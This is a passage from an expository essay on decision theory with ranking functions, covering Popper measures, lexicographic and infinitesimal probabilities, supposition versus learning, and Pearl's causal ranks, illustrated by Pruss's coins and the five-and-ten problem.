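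Even with that correction, the sum is a poor guide to whether the driver should overtake on the bend. Let ν be 0 for catching this ferry, 1 for catching the next and 4 for a collision. If the driver overtakes, the best outcome has the sum 0 + 0 = 0 and a collision has 4 + 2 = 6. Staying behind has the sum 1. The smallest sum determines an act's value, so the collision doesn't count and by this rule the driver ought to overtake. The rule finds the best world that isn't too surprising, which suits deciding what ought to be the case better than deciding which risks to take.

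Law was one reason for pursuing the connection. Spohn (2022), in *Das Räsonieren mit bedingten Normen* ("Reasoning with conditional norms"), begins by observing that laws are full of conditional obligations with exceptions, which the material conditional cannot represent. He extends the analogy between a person's beliefs and an authority's norms to the Ramsey test.

Spohn (2025), in *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*, modifies Giang and Shenoy's theory in a way that links it to conditional deontic logic. He calls the extension of ranking theory to decisions "wanting" and their paper the only proposal so far. Pearl and others had offered decision rules earlier, but Giang and Shenoy note that none of these rested on axioms for preference. Spohn defends his modification by what it makes possible in deontic logic and legal theory. This defense doesn't bear on Pruss's coins.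 Their ranks are the same, so no modification can distinguish them as long as ranks and values remain the only inputs.

### Deciding without probabilities

The three tests from the beginning were whether an expectation is defined, graded and non-trivial. For an act of finite rank, the rules fare as follows.

| Rule | Defined | Graded | Depends on what the act would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome not disbelieved | yes | no | with the notes, but not on the bend |
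| Order of magnitude, applied to losses | yes | in whole steps | with the notes and on the bend |
| Pearl's two integers | unless ambiguous | in whole steps | on the bend, and with the notes if $10 is a step above $5 |
| Giang and Shenoy's pairs | yes | in whole steps | with the notes and on the bend |
| Choquet integral | yes, once c is fixed | yes | with the notes and on the bend |
| Sum of wishes and conditional ranks | yes | in whole steps | with the notes, but not on the bend |

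None of these rules distinguishes between the coins, but their defenders can reply that most decisions are not like a coin toss. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the objective probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. He thought business decisions usually deal with situations too unusual for statistics to guide them. Giang and Shenoy chose earthquakes for the same reason, and quote the United States Geological Survey's statement that scientists have never predicted a major one. The homeowner can still say which intensities would surprise her more, and her ranks record this without a made-up probability distribution.

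Sets of probabilities are another response to Knightian uncertainty. An agent that can't settle on one probability for rain may use every value between 0.3 and 0.6, and each act then has a range of expected utilities. As Spohn points out, the agent still needs a rule for comparing the ranges, and this reopens the old dispute between cautious and adventurous rules. Ranks at least give the agent a single state of belief, with a precise account of how it changes.

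The computer scientist Joseph Halpern put all these proposals in a general framework. He represents beliefs by plausibility measures, whose values need not be numbers and need not all be comparable. The only requirements are that the empty proposition has the lowest value, the set of all worlds has the highest, and a proposition is at least as plausible as any proposition that implies it. With Francis Chu, he defined a generalised expected utility, in which other operations can replace the usual multiplication and addition. Giang and Shenoy's rule, for example, replaces multiplication with addition and addition with the minimum.

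The framework shows that a rule without probabilities can have the same structure as expected utility. This is little evidence that the rule is good, because Chu and Halpern proved that every preference order over acts, however foolish, maximises some generalised expected utility. The justification has to come from the axioms or from what people can do with the theory, and Spohn is dissatisfied with both. He finds little discussion of whether anyone ought to obey the various sets of axioms. To his knowledge, nobody has rebuilt statistics, planning or game theory on these foundations, and he wonders what a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players choose their acts at random with set probabilities, could mean in these terms. He concludes that the decision theory needs more work, but he would keep ranks, which he thinks have earned their place as a theory of belief.

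Pruss's coins are a case of what Knight called risk. The agent knows that the loaded coin has a one in four chance of landing heads, no matter how sure it is that it will leave the coin fair. To use that knowledge, it needs a state of belief that can assign heads a probability of 1/4 conditional on a possibility it disbelieves.

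## Probabilities at every rank

An agent can be certain that it will leave the coin fair and still have exact odds for how the loaded coin would land, if it keeps more than one probability measure. One measure covers the worlds it doesn't disbelieve, and further measures cover the worlds it disbelieves. The agent can then calculate expected utility in the usual way for every act of finite rank. Philosophers and economists reached this idea by different routes. The philosophers began by changing which concept probability theory treats as basic.

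### Conditional probability first

The ratio formula calculates conditional probabilities from unconditional ones. Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi independently took conditional probability as given instead, so that the unconditional probability of A is P(A|W), where W is the set of all worlds.

Spohn's *The Representation of Popper Measures* (1986) sets out the axioms for such a function. The condition B in P(A|B) must come from a list of permitted conditions, which never includes the empty set.

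1. Given any condition B, P is an ordinary probability measure, and P(B|B) = 1.
2. P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C), if C and "B and C" are both conditions.
3. If A has a positive probability given some condition, then A is a condition too.

A function that obeys all three is a Popper measure. The list may include propositions whose unconditional probability is 0, and in a "full" system it includes every non-empty proposition.

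Let L be a condition in Pruss's example, although P(L|W) = 0 because the agent is sure it will leave the coin fair. Take heads for A, L for B and W for C. The second axiom becomes

P(heads and L|W) = P(heads|L) × P(L|W), or 0 = 1/4 × 0,

which is true. Under the ratio formula the agent would have to recover the 1/4 from this equation by dividing by 0. With a Popper measure the 1/4 is part of the agent's state from the start, and the equation is only a check that the numbers fit together.

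Mathematicians usually handle conditions of probability 0 differently, by conditioning on a whole family of propositions at once. This method determines the conditional probabilities only up to exceptions whose total probability is 0. That is enough for most applied work, but not here, because the loaded coin is one of those exceptions.

### A sequence of ordinary measures

A Popper measure contains a number for every pair of a proposition and a condition, which makes it hard to picture. Spohn proved that a sequence of ordinary probability measures, π0, π1, π2 and so on, holds the same information. For each measure in the sequence there must be a set to which it gives probability 1 and to which all the earlier measures give probability 0. To condition on A, the agent goes to the first measure that gives A a positive probability and applies the ratio formula there:

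P(B|A) = πn(A and B) / πn(A), where πn is the first measure with πn(A) > 0.

When there are finitely many worlds, *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern 2018) gives a procedure for deriving the sequence from a full Popper measure. The agent first finds U0, the smallest set that has probability 1. It then finds U1, the smallest set that has probability 1 given that the true world lies outside U0, and continues in this way until no worlds remain. The probabilities given U0 are π0, those given U1 are π1, and so on. For the coin, U0 contains the two worlds in which the agent leaves it fair, each with probability 1/2. U1 contains the two worlds in which the agent loads it, with probability 1/4 for heads and 3/4 for tails.

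This is the same procedure that turned a simple conditional function into layers of worlds. Spohn shows that if we keep only the propositions that have probability 1 given each condition, we get a simple conditional function. A Popper measure is therefore a plausibility order with probabilities inside each layer.

When there are infinitely many worlds, there may be no smallest set of probability 1, so Spohn's proof groups propositions into classes instead. Two propositions belong to the same class if each has a positive probability given that at least one of them is true. If B has probability 0 given "A or B", B belongs to a later class than A. Spohn assumes that probabilities are countably additive, which means that for any infinite list of mutually incompatible propositions, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. He shows that the classes then form a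 sequence in which any group of classes has a first member, and that each class supplies one measure. Bas van Fraassen had represented Popper measures by families of probability measures in 1976, but in general several families could represent the same Popper measure. In Spohn's version, exactly one sequence represents each Popper measure.

### Changing one's mind twice

Suppose the agent notices its hand moving towards the loading switch and becomes convinced that it is about to load the coin. Its probabilities are now its old probabilities conditional on L. Before it touches the switch, it still has good reason to ask what leaving the coin fair would be worth. It can't get the new conditional probabilities simply by adding L to every condition, because the new P(heads|F) would then be the old P(heads|F and L), and "F and L" is empty. The agent would be able to value loading the coin but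 not leaving it fair, which is the original difficulty with the acts exchanged.

The agent could keep the measure for F and place it behind the measure for L, but it would then need a rule for rearranging layers. Lexicographic and natural revision fail here, as they did for plain belief, because the sequence records only the order of its measures. *Ordinal Conditional Functions* credits William Harper with pointing out in 1976 that Popper measures are inadequate for this reason.

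Spohn's remedy in the same paper is to give each proposition a pair, consisting of a rank and a real number between 0 and 1. He left out the technical details, which he thought fairly straightforward. In the simplest version, the second number is the proposition's probability according to the measure at its rank. L has the pair (1, 1), and "loaded and heads" has (1, 1/4). The proposition that the coin lands heads has (0, 1/2), because the least disbelieved worlds with heads are worlds with a fair coin. If A and "A and B" have the same rank, P(B|A) is the second number of "A and B" divided by that of A. If "A and B" has a higher rank, P(B|A) is 0.

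A state of this kind is a ranked probability. When the agent sees its hand move, it can accept with firmness 2 that it will load the coin. Loading the coin (L) then moves to rank 0 and leaving it fair (F) moves to rank 2, and each keeps its probabilities. Leaving the coin fair still gives a half chance of $5, so the agent can withdraw its hand.

In five-and-ten, taking a genuine $10 note had rank 3, taking a forged one had rank 4, and each world had probability 1 at its own rank. If a cashier's remark brings the two worlds to the same rank, the agent needs a probability that the note it would take is forged, and its earlier state doesn't determine one. So the news must come with a probability as well as a firmness. Spohn's most general rule for ranks already takes a similar input, a small ranking function over the propositions that experience affects. Here the input would be a small ranked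 probability.

### Pruss's coin worked out

The whole state is four lines long.

| World | Rank | Probability at that rank | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, heads | 0 | 1/2 | $5 |
| Fair coin, tails | 0 | 1/2 | $1 |
| Loaded coin, heads | 1 | 1/4 | $5 |
| Loaded coin, tails | 1 | 3/4 | $1 |

The agent values each act in the same way. It finds the lowest rank at which the act occurs, takes the measure at that rank, conditions it on the act by the ratio formula, and averages the payoffs:

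EU(F), at rank 0 = 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $1 = $3

EU(L), at rank 1 = 1/4 × $5 + 3/4 × $1 = $2

The agent compares the two acts while believing that it will not load the coin, and it leaves the coin fair. If the loading went the other way, the last two probabilities would swap and L would be worth $4. The agent would then decide to load the coin, so L would have rank 0 and F rank 1. L would still be worth $4 and F $3, so the agent would have no reason to change back.

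The two sums come from different ranks, and nothing in the comparison discounts the second for being less believable. This is as it should be. The agent wants to know how things would go if it loaded the coin, and its doubt that it will do so is no evidence about how the coin would land. The earlier result that conditional ranks survive any change in the agent's confidence about its choice carries over to the probabilities. Suppose that every world in which the agent loads the coin moves by the same number of ranks, and that the probabilities of these worlds are all multiplied by the same factor m. Then for any outcome o at the act's lowest rank,

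P′(o|L) = m × π(o and L) / (m × π(L)) = π(o and L) / π(L) = P(o|L).

The ratio does not depend on the shift in rank, and m cancels, so the answer is $2 whether L has rank 1 or rank 30. It is also $2 if the agent is no longer sure it will not take L, so that both acts have rank 0 and L has probability 0.2. The loaded worlds then have probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, and (0.05 × $5 + 0.15 × $1) / 0.2 = $2.

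The same calculation works in cases where the rules without probabilities failed. For example, if the agent supposes that it buys one of a thousand tickets in a lottery with a $10 prize, it values the ticket at one cent.

### Dice that land on an edge

Economists reached a similar structure by starting from preferences. In standard theory, an agent that gives an event probability 0 is indifferent between any two acts that differ only if that event happens. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, objected that this allows an agent to pick an act that is never better than another and sometimes worse. It also leaves the agent with no preferences to guide it if the event does happen. Ruling out probability 0 would fix both problems, but they thought that too restrictive, particularly for game theory.

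Blume and colleagues keep most of the usual axioms but weaken the Archimedean axiom. It requires that if an agent prefers x to y and y to z, some gamble between x and z is better than y and another is worse, so no outcome can be infinitely more important than another. Blume and colleagues require this only for acts that differ in a single state of the world. They prove that the agent's preferences then correspond to a utility function and a sequence of probability measures. Each act has one expected utility for each measure. The sequence is called a lexicographic probability system because the agent compares acts by the first expected utility and goes on to the second only if the first ones tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only if the first letters agree.

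Their example is a die that may come to rest on a face, an edge or a corner. The first measure gives each of the six faces 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. One bet pays $v if the die shows face 1. Another pays $1 if it shows face 2 or lands on any edge. Under the first measure the bets are worth v/6 and 1/6, so the agent prefers the first bet if v is above 1, however slightly. If v is exactly 1, the second measure breaks the tie in favour of the second bet. No value of v makes the agent indifferent.

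The sequences that represent Popper measures are lexicographic systems whose measures deal, roughly speaking, with separate sets of worlds. In a general lexicographic system, the measures may overlap. In Halpern's example, the first measure treats two worlds as equally likely, and the second measure gives the first world probability 1. An agent with this system prefers a bet that pays $1 in the first world to one that pays $1 in the second, but it prefers a bet that pays any more than $1 in the second world to one that pays $1 in the first. No Popper measure produces these preferences. Blume and colleagues also consider an Archimedean axiom of intermediate strength, which leads to something close to the conditional probability systems that the economist Roger Myerson introduced in 1986. Myerson's systems assign a probability measure to every non-empty event in a finite set and obey the same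 multiplication rule as Popper measures.

Lexicographic systems don't solve the problem of changing one's mind twice. When an agent conditions on some news, it drops every measure that gives the news probability 0. After it learns that the die landed on an edge, it no longer has the measure for the faces and can't recover it if the report proves wrong.

### Infinitely small probabilities

The third approach keeps the ratio formula but allows probabilities to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Mathematicians have constructed number systems that contain infinitesimals and allow division by them. Suppose the agent gives loading the coin an infinitesimal probability ε, which it splits into ε/4 for heads and 3ε/4 for tails. Then P(heads|L) = (ε/4) / ε = 1/4.

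Spohn uses such numbers to explain why ranks behave so much like probabilities, and he credits the explanation mainly to Kurt Weichselberger. Suppose that every probability P(A) is of the same order of magnitude as some power εⁿ, meaning that P(A) divided by εⁿ is neither infinitely large nor infinitely small. Let n be the rank of A. Adding probabilities then corresponds to taking the minimum of their ranks, multiplying them to adding their ranks, and dividing them to subtracting their ranks. Propositions that are independent under the probabilities are also independent under the ranks. If a probability is approximately r × εⁿ, Spohn's pair for it consists of the rank n and the real number r. For the loaded coin landing heads, n is 1 and r is 1/4.

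Spohn preferred the standard version and did not want to base his theory on these nonstandard numbers. His later survey of ranking theory also mentions Giang and Shenoy's (1999) way of relating ranks to probabilities, which needs neither infinitesimals nor Popper measures.

### How far the systems agree

Halpern compared Popper measures, lexicographic systems and infinitesimal probabilities. If there are finitely many worlds, Popper measures correspond one to one with lexicographic systems of the special kind. For every lexicographic system, special or not, there is an infinitesimal probability that ranks all gambles with real-valued payoffs in the same order, and vice versa. A sequence of three measures becomes an infinitesimal probability when the first is weighted by 1 − ε − ε², the second by ε and the third by ε².

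With infinitely many worlds, the agreement depends on the assumptions. Spohn's theorem holds for countably additive measures but not without that condition. In an example Halpern credits to Stalnaker, someone chooses a natural number so that, given any finite set of numbers, each member is equally likely. A Popper measure can represent this, but no sequence of measures generates that Popper measure, because one measure in the sequence would have to give every natural number the same positive probability, and the total would exceed 1. Infinitesimals can represent the example by giving each number probability ε. They are strictly more general than lexicographic systems when there are infinitely many worlds, even if everything is countably additive.

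The philosopher Vann McGee concluded that Popper measures and infinitesimal probabilities "amount to the same thing". Similarly, Brickhill and Horsten (2016) proved that each infinitesimal probability function of a certain kind is infinitely close to some Popper function, and vice versa. Halpern accepts the mathematics behind McGee's view but not the conclusion, because infinitely close functions can lead to different choices. If one world has probability 1/2 + ε and the other 1/2 − ε, the agent prefers a bet on the first world to the same bet on the second. Under the nearby Popper measure, both worlds have probability 1/2, so the agent is indifferent.

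These differences don't matter for Pruss's coin. There are four worlds, the acts don't overlap, and the gap between $3 and $2 isn't infinitesimal, so the fair coin is the best choice under every system. Lee (2012), in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, warns that a lexicographic system becomes less natural to read as a set of beliefs conditional on events of probability 0 when the space of possibilities contains redundancies. This problem is acute for beliefs about other people's lexicographic beliefs, but it doesn't arise for a single agent and a coin.

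### Objections to the extra numbers

The result in Pruss's example depends entirely on the 1/4, but the axioms would accept any other probability in its place, since 0 = 3/4 × 0 is as true as 0 = 1/4 × 0. An agent with 3/4 in its state would load the coin. Adding probabilities makes expectations finer, but the agent can still be wrong about a disbelieved act in the same way as it could with a badly chosen plausibility order.

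Those who hold that probabilities are dispositions to bet have a stronger objection. We learn that someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 by seeing which odds she accepts. But an agent sure it will leave the coin fair expects to gain nothing, at any odds, from a bet that pays only if it loads the coin. So no bet on events it expects would distinguish an agent whose state includes a probability of 1/4 from one whose state includes 3/4.

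Blume and colleagues can answer this, because in their theory preferences do reveal the later measures. They define preference conditional on an event by comparing two acts that differ only if the event happens. Suppose we offer the agent a free choice between $1 if it loads the coin and tails comes up, and $r if it loads the coin and heads comes up. Both bets are worth nothing by its first measure, so the second decides. By that measure they are worth 3/4 × $1 and 1/4 × $r, so the agent switches from tails to heads when r passes 3, which reveals odds of three to one for tails. (Even then, the bet adds only 75 cents to the value of loading the coin, bringing it to $2.75, so it gives the agent no reason to load the coin.) But the agent wouldn't pay a cent to exchange one bet for the other, because losing a cent for certain counts at the first level. The test works only if the agent cares about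 ties, and an observer can't easily tell a preference between two free bets from a whim.

Often the agent doesn't need such a test, because it can get the probabilities from opinions that bets on expected events do reveal. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the $10 note is forged, and that its choice doesn't affect this, the same 5% applies on the supposition that it takes the note. The 1/4 for the loaded coin comes from what it knows about the loading. The objection still applies to outcomes that the agent can't connect to anything it would bet on now, such as its own state of mind after acting quite out of character.

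Pruss has a different worry, about conditional probabilities that aren't defined as ratios. He called them "not unproblematic" in the case of the coin, and an earlier post suggests why. Pruss (2013) asked for a Popper measure under which, given that a point lies on a curve, the probability that it lies on a particular stretch is proportional to the length of that stretch. Suppose a spiral of infinite length inside a circle is cut into pieces of length 1. Given the spiral, at least one piece must have positive probability, by countable additivity, and all the pieces must have the same probability, by the condition about length. The total would then exceed 1, so the measure can't exist. Pruss suspected that in Popper measures "there is too much that ends up negligible" for them to improve much on ordinary probability.

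That is a drawback for anyone who wants to condition on every curve in the plane. It doesn't arise for an agent with a few acts and finitely many outcomes, which can choose any odds for each layer and always get a Popper measure. Pruss's other suggestion for the coin was to give the agent a separate "suppositional" probability function for each act, not derived from anything else. He wondered whether we would have to add such functions to the conditional and unconditional probabilities that people already have. An agent with a ranked probability can derive all three from a single state.

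### What is left for the ranks

An agent with probabilities doesn't need ranks for a single choice, since an act's own rank drops out of its value. Halpern shows this indirectly with conditions that form a tree, where the topmost conditions divide up all the worlds and any others subdivide those. A list of acts is the simplest such tree. Any assignment of countably additive measures to the conditions comes from some sequence of measures, and often from many. An agent that has only the odds for F and the odds for L could have F before L, L before F, or both in one layer. The acts are worth $3 and $2 in every case, so we can't infer from their values which act the agent expects to perform.

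The ranks matter once the agent considers a condition that covers several acts. If it learns only that it won't take the $5, it has to know whether it is more likely to choose the $10 note or the sealed envelope, and it can't work that out from separate odds for each act. The ranks also matter whenever the agent changes its mind and may have to change it back.

Giving different ranks to the outcomes of one act can also lead to bad decisions. The driver behind the lorry gave overtaking rank 6 and a collision rank 8. The measure at rank 6 gives collisions probability zero, so overtaking is worth as much as catching the ferry, and she overtakes, however terrible a collision would be. Comparing acts by the later measures as well doesn't help, because those only break ties. Suppose catching this ferry has utility 4, catching the next one 3 and a collision −10,000. If she puts the collision at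 rank 6 too, with a probability of one in a thousand, overtaking is worth 0.999 × 4 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −6, and she stays behind the lorry.

So a driver who uses ranked probabilities has to be sparing about ranking outcomes above an act. If she places an outcome even one rank above the act, no finite loss could make that outcome worth considering. She can safely place her own overtaking at a high rank, because that rank has no effect on what overtaking is worth.

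## Learning that an act was done and supposing it done

The value of overtaking to the driver did not depend on how firmly she expected to stay behind the lorry, because nothing that might lead her to overtake would also change what was round the bend. But an agent may think that it would perform an act only if something had gone wrong, and that the same problem would spoil the result. The result it expects then depends on whether it learns that the act was done or only supposes so.

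### A fault that explains the act

Suppose the agent in five-and-ten believes that it will take the $5 and that its circuits are sound. A fault, D, has rank 1. The fault would make the agent equally ready to take either note and unable to spend a $10 note. Without the fault, taking the $10 has conditional rank 3. With it, both acts have conditional rank 0, since neither is surprising. The rank of each world is the rank of the fault (or of its absence) plus the conditional rank of the act.

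| World | The agent can spend | Rank | Rank given that it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, takes the $5 | $5 | 0 + 0 = 0 | ∞ |
| No fault, takes the $10 | $10 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Fault, takes the $5 | $5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | ∞ |
| Fault, takes the $10 | nothing | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Taking the $10 has rank 1. Given that it takes the $10, the agent believes with firmness 2 that it has the fault, so it expects to end up with nothing and takes the $5. Adding a probability measure at each rank doesn't help, because at rank 1 the agent takes the $10 only in a world with the fault, so the act's expected value is $0.

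When the agent revises by an act, it treats the act as something it has learned, and it explains a surprising act in the least surprising way, which here is a fault. An engineer who saw this machine take the $10 would suspect a fault too, with good reason. The agent goes wrong when it uses this belief to choose. If its circuits are sound, taking the $10 would have given it $10, but it never takes the $10 and so never finds out. Everything it does observe agrees with its beliefs, since it takes the $5, gets $5 and shows no sign of damage. Becoming surer that it will take the $5 doesn't help, because that doesn't change what it expects given that it takes the $10. The cosmic-ray agent in *Embedded Agency* went wrong in a similar way, but here none of the ranks looks unreasonable on its own.

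If the fault has rank d and a sound agent's taking the $10 has rank a, then conditional on taking the $10, the agent believes it has the fault whenever d is smaller than a. So the more reliably a sound agent takes the $5, the more strongly taking the $10 indicates damage. A diagnostic test that raised d from 1 to 4 would make this agent expect $10.

But a depends on what the agent would choose. Suppose the agent had started out expecting to take the $10 if it was sound. The no-fault world where it takes the $10 would then have rank 0, the no-fault world where it takes the $5 would have rank 3, and the two worlds with the fault would still have rank 1. Given that it takes the $10, this agent believes with firmness 1 that it is sound, so it expects to get $10 and chooses that act. Two agents with the same circuits and notes can therefore make different choices, and each choice confirms what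 the agent expected of itself.

### Supposing needs no explanation

In *Supposing versus learning*, Bonanno takes up Isaac Levi's remark that changing one's beliefs requires some justification, while supposing something does not. A person who learns that she was wrong has to work out why, whereas a person who supposes something "for the sake of argument" can keep as many of her other beliefs as possible.

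In Bonanno's example, Bob has complained for years about his long commute. A friend views three houses with him and later hears that he has made an offer on one. The friend believes it was house A, the nearest to Bob's work. If someone asks the friend to suppose it wasn't A, he can go on believing that Bob cares most about distance, and conclude that it was B, the next nearest. If he learns from a reliable source that it wasn't A, he may instead decide that size mattered to Bob as well, and conclude that it was C. Bonanno also cites experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2012), in which supposing something changed people's probabilities less than learning it did.

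Another of his examples comes from Stalnaker. A speaker believes that General Smith sends only brave men into battle, that the general judges courage better than the speaker does, and that Private Jones is a coward. The speaker therefore believes that Jones would run away if he were sent into battle. But if he learned that the general had sent Jones, the speaker would conclude that Jones was brave and would not run. Stalnaker takes the first "if" to be about causes and the second to be about how the speaker would change his mind. Bonanno thinks both are about the speaker's beliefs, and that the difference is between supposing and learning.

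Suppose the general himself is deciding whether to send Jones, whom he thinks a coward. If he revises his beliefs by "I send Jones", he reasons that he sends only brave men, so Jones must be brave and will stand his ground. If he chooses on that basis, he may send a coward into battle. Treating an act as something he has learned makes the general too optimistic, whereas the same mistake made the agent with the notes too pessimistic.

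Bonanno uses the distinction to defend AGM. Most writers read K∗A as what the agent believes after learning A, which has made the success postulate controversial. He shows that K∗A can instead represent what the agent believes on supposing A. In his model, the agent believes B on the supposition that A if, for every state the agent considers possible, B is true in the states closest to that state where A is true. The success postulate then requires the agent to believe "if A were the case, A would be the case", which nobody could dispute. Bonanno grants that few authors read AGM this way, and he leaves open whether there is a precise way to settle which reading suits the axioms better.

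This answers an objection to AGM, but it doesn't tell the agent with the notes what to expect, because the postulates still allow any plausibility order. Among the worlds where the agent takes the $10, an order that ranks the one with the fault as most plausible suits an agent that learns it has taken the note. The reverse order suits an agent that supposes it has taken the note, so an agent that intends to choose by revision needs the reverse order.

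### Changing each possible world separately

When an agent has no view on whether A is true, AGM does constrain what it may suppose, and the result can be wrong. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2022) gives a version of a well-known case. Philippa knows that a dim room contains a book and a magazine, one on the table and the other on the floor, but she can't see which is which. She considers what would be true if the book were on the floor. Putting the book there would not move the magazine, so she should still have no view about where the magazine is. But the supposition is compatible with what she believes, so the preservation postulate requires her to keep the belief that one of the two is on the table, and she has to conclude that the magazine is there.

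Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed a different operation for such cases, now called KM update, and published postulates for it in 1992. The agent replaces each world it considers possible with the nearest world or worlds in which A is true. It then believes whatever is true in all the replacements.

| World that Philippa considers possible | Nearest world with the book on the floor |
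|---|---|
| Book on the floor, magazine on the table | the same world |
| Book on the table, magazine on the floor | both on the floor |

After updating, Philippa has no view about the magazine. AGM revision looks for the most plausible A-worlds overall, whereas KM update starts from each possible world in turn. The postulate that best expresses this is one Eva and colleagues call Compositionality. With ⋄ for update and ∩ for what two belief sets have in common,

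if K = K₁ ∩ K₂, then K⋄A = (K₁⋄A) ∩ (K₂⋄A).

The agent with the notes considers only one world possible, in which it has no fault and takes the $5. The nearest world in which it takes the $10 seems to differ only in the choice and its effects, so the fault is still absent and the agent gets $10. If the agent instead had no view about the fault, so that D had rank 0, update would leave it expecting either $10 or nothing, depending on the fault. Revision would make it believe with firmness 3 that it had the fault, even though the supposition that it takes the $10 contradicts nothing it believes.

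Like AGM revision, KM update is defined for every act that the agent performs in at least one world. It also leaves just as much open, because its postulates don't determine which worlds are nearest. An agent that counted "fault, takes the $10" as the nearest world would again expect nothing from taking the $10.

Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern doubted that revision and update differ deeply. Katsuno and Mendelzon use revision for news about an unchanging world and update for news that the world has changed. But if every statement carries a time, as in "the book is on the floor at noon", all news is about an unchanging history. Eva and colleagues find this persuasive about learning, but still think the distinction is valuable for supposing. The choice of notes supports them, because putting a time on the fault and a later time on the act doesn't determine whether the agent should hold the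 fault fixed while it supposes the act.

### Beliefs and probabilities under two kinds of supposition

English marks the same distinction by the mood of the verb. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did. If we suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. Eva and colleagues call these indicative and subjunctive supposition, and combine this distinction with one between accepting something outright and giving it a probability.

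| | Outright acceptance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Indicative | AGM revision | conditional probability |
| Subjunctive | KM update | imaging |

David Lewis's imaging is a probabilistic counterpart of KM update. It moves the probability of each world where the supposition is false to the nearest world where it is true.

People often say that conditional probability is to AGM as imaging is to KM update. Eva and colleagues test this claim by assuming that an agent accepts whatever has a probability of at least t, for some threshold t above 1/2, and checking which postulates the agent's suppositions obey.

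An agent who uses conditional probability obeys all the AGM postulates if their beliefs are consistent and closed under consequence and the threshold t is at most about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. If t is above that value but below 1, preservation can fail. Suppose a traveller gives a probability of 0.80 to no snow and a punctual train, 0.12 to snow and a punctual train, and 0.08 to snow and a late train. With a threshold of 0.9, she believes that the train will be punctual (probability 0.92) and has no view about snow. But given snow, the probability of a punctual train is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, so she stops believing that it will be punctual. With a threshold of 0.6, she already believes that it won't snow, so snow contradicts her beliefs and preservation doesn't apply.

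An agent that uses imaging obeys all the KM postulates at every threshold, provided its beliefs are consistent and closed under a logic that includes Stalnaker's conditional. Conditions of this sort don't make conditional probability satisfy the KM postulates or imaging satisfy the AGM postulates, because at any threshold conditional probability can violate Compositionality and imaging can violate preservation.

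So an agent can't turn one kind of supposition into the other by adding probabilities to its beliefs, because ranked probabilities are still conditional probabilities. The agent with the notes would need to suppose the act in a different way.

### Cutting the link from the fault to the act

KM update gives the agent beliefs without grades. A version for ranks has to distinguish what an act is evidence for from what it brings about. As Spohn warned, revision captures only what the act is evidence for. Taking the $10 is a reason to believe in the fault, but it doesn't cause the fault.

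Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992), in *Rank-based Systems*, add a causal network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the fault case, arrows run from the fault to the act and from both to what the agent can spend. The rank of a world is the sum, over all variables, of how surprising each variable's value would be given the values of its direct causes. The first table followed this rule, for example by adding 0 for the absence of a fault and 3 for a sound agent taking the $10.

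When the agent supposes that it performs A, it removes the term for A from that sum. Pearl restates the formula:

κ_A(w) = κ(w) − κ(A | the direct causes of A as they are in w), if A is true in w

κ_A(w) = ∞, if A is false in w.

Conditioning subtracts the same number, κ(A), from every world where A is true. Here the number depends on the world.

| World | Rank | On learning that it took the $10 | On supposing that it takes the $10 |
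|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, takes the $10, can spend $10 | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Fault, takes the $10, can spend nothing | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The fault keeps the rank of 1 it had before the agent considered the act. The agent believes with firmness 1 that taking the $10 would give it $10 to spend, so it takes the note. In the diagram, the agent has cut the arrow from the fault to the act, so it no longer needs the fault to explain why it takes the $10.

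If an act has no causes in the network, the formula subtracts κ(A) from the rank of every world and gives the same result as conditioning. Conditional ranks were therefore adequate when a forged note was the only worry, since a forgery does not influence which note the agent takes. Pearl gives an everyday example in which the two methods differ. Someone who finds the ground wet during a drought learns something about the cause, perhaps that it rained, but someone who watered the ground does not.

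His own paper from the following year deals with an agent that has already observed something. An observation raises every world that conflicts with it to rank ∞, but the act may be meant to bring about just such a world. A robot in a dark room has excluded every world where the light is on, and it wants to know whether the switch would turn the light on. Pearl therefore compares the world w after the act with the worlds w′ that the agent considered possible before it. After observing C, the rank of w on doing A is

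κ_A(w|C) = κ(w) − T(w) + the smallest value, over all w′, of [S(w, w′) + κ(w′|C)].

T(w) is the sum of the terms for the variables that the act sets and the variables that have no causes in the network. S(w, w′) adds a penalty of at least 1 for each variable that differs between w′ and w even though the act didn't set it and nothing caused it to change. The smallest value is therefore the degree of surprise of the least surprising way w could have come about.

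In Pearl's example, a normal switch turns the light on when it is up, and an upside-down switch, which has rank 1, turns it on when it is down. The room is dark, so either the switch is normal and down (rank 0) or it is upside-down and up (rank 1). If the robot pushes the switch up, the light comes on in a world of rank 0, and the room stays dark only if the switch is upside-down, which has rank 1. So the robot ought to push it up. Then it finds that the switch is already up and concludes that it is upside-down. If the robot now pushes the switch down, the light comes on in a world of rank 0, and the room stays dark only if the switch has become normal by itself, which has rank 1. So the robot now ought to push it down. When the robot supposes an act that changes the light, it keeps what it has learned about the switch.

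### Belief and counterfactual distance

Philosophers more often express what an act would bring about with counterfactual conditionals, such as "if I took the $10, I would get $10". Huber (2014), in *New Foundations for Counterfactuals*, connects them to ranks. He takes as basic a notion of counterfactual distance, a whole number that measures how far away the closest worlds are in which a proposition is true. His Royal Rule concerns an ideal agent's initial ranks:

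κ(A | the closest A-worlds are at distance n, and E) = n,

where E is any further information that doesn't override what the agent knows about the distance.

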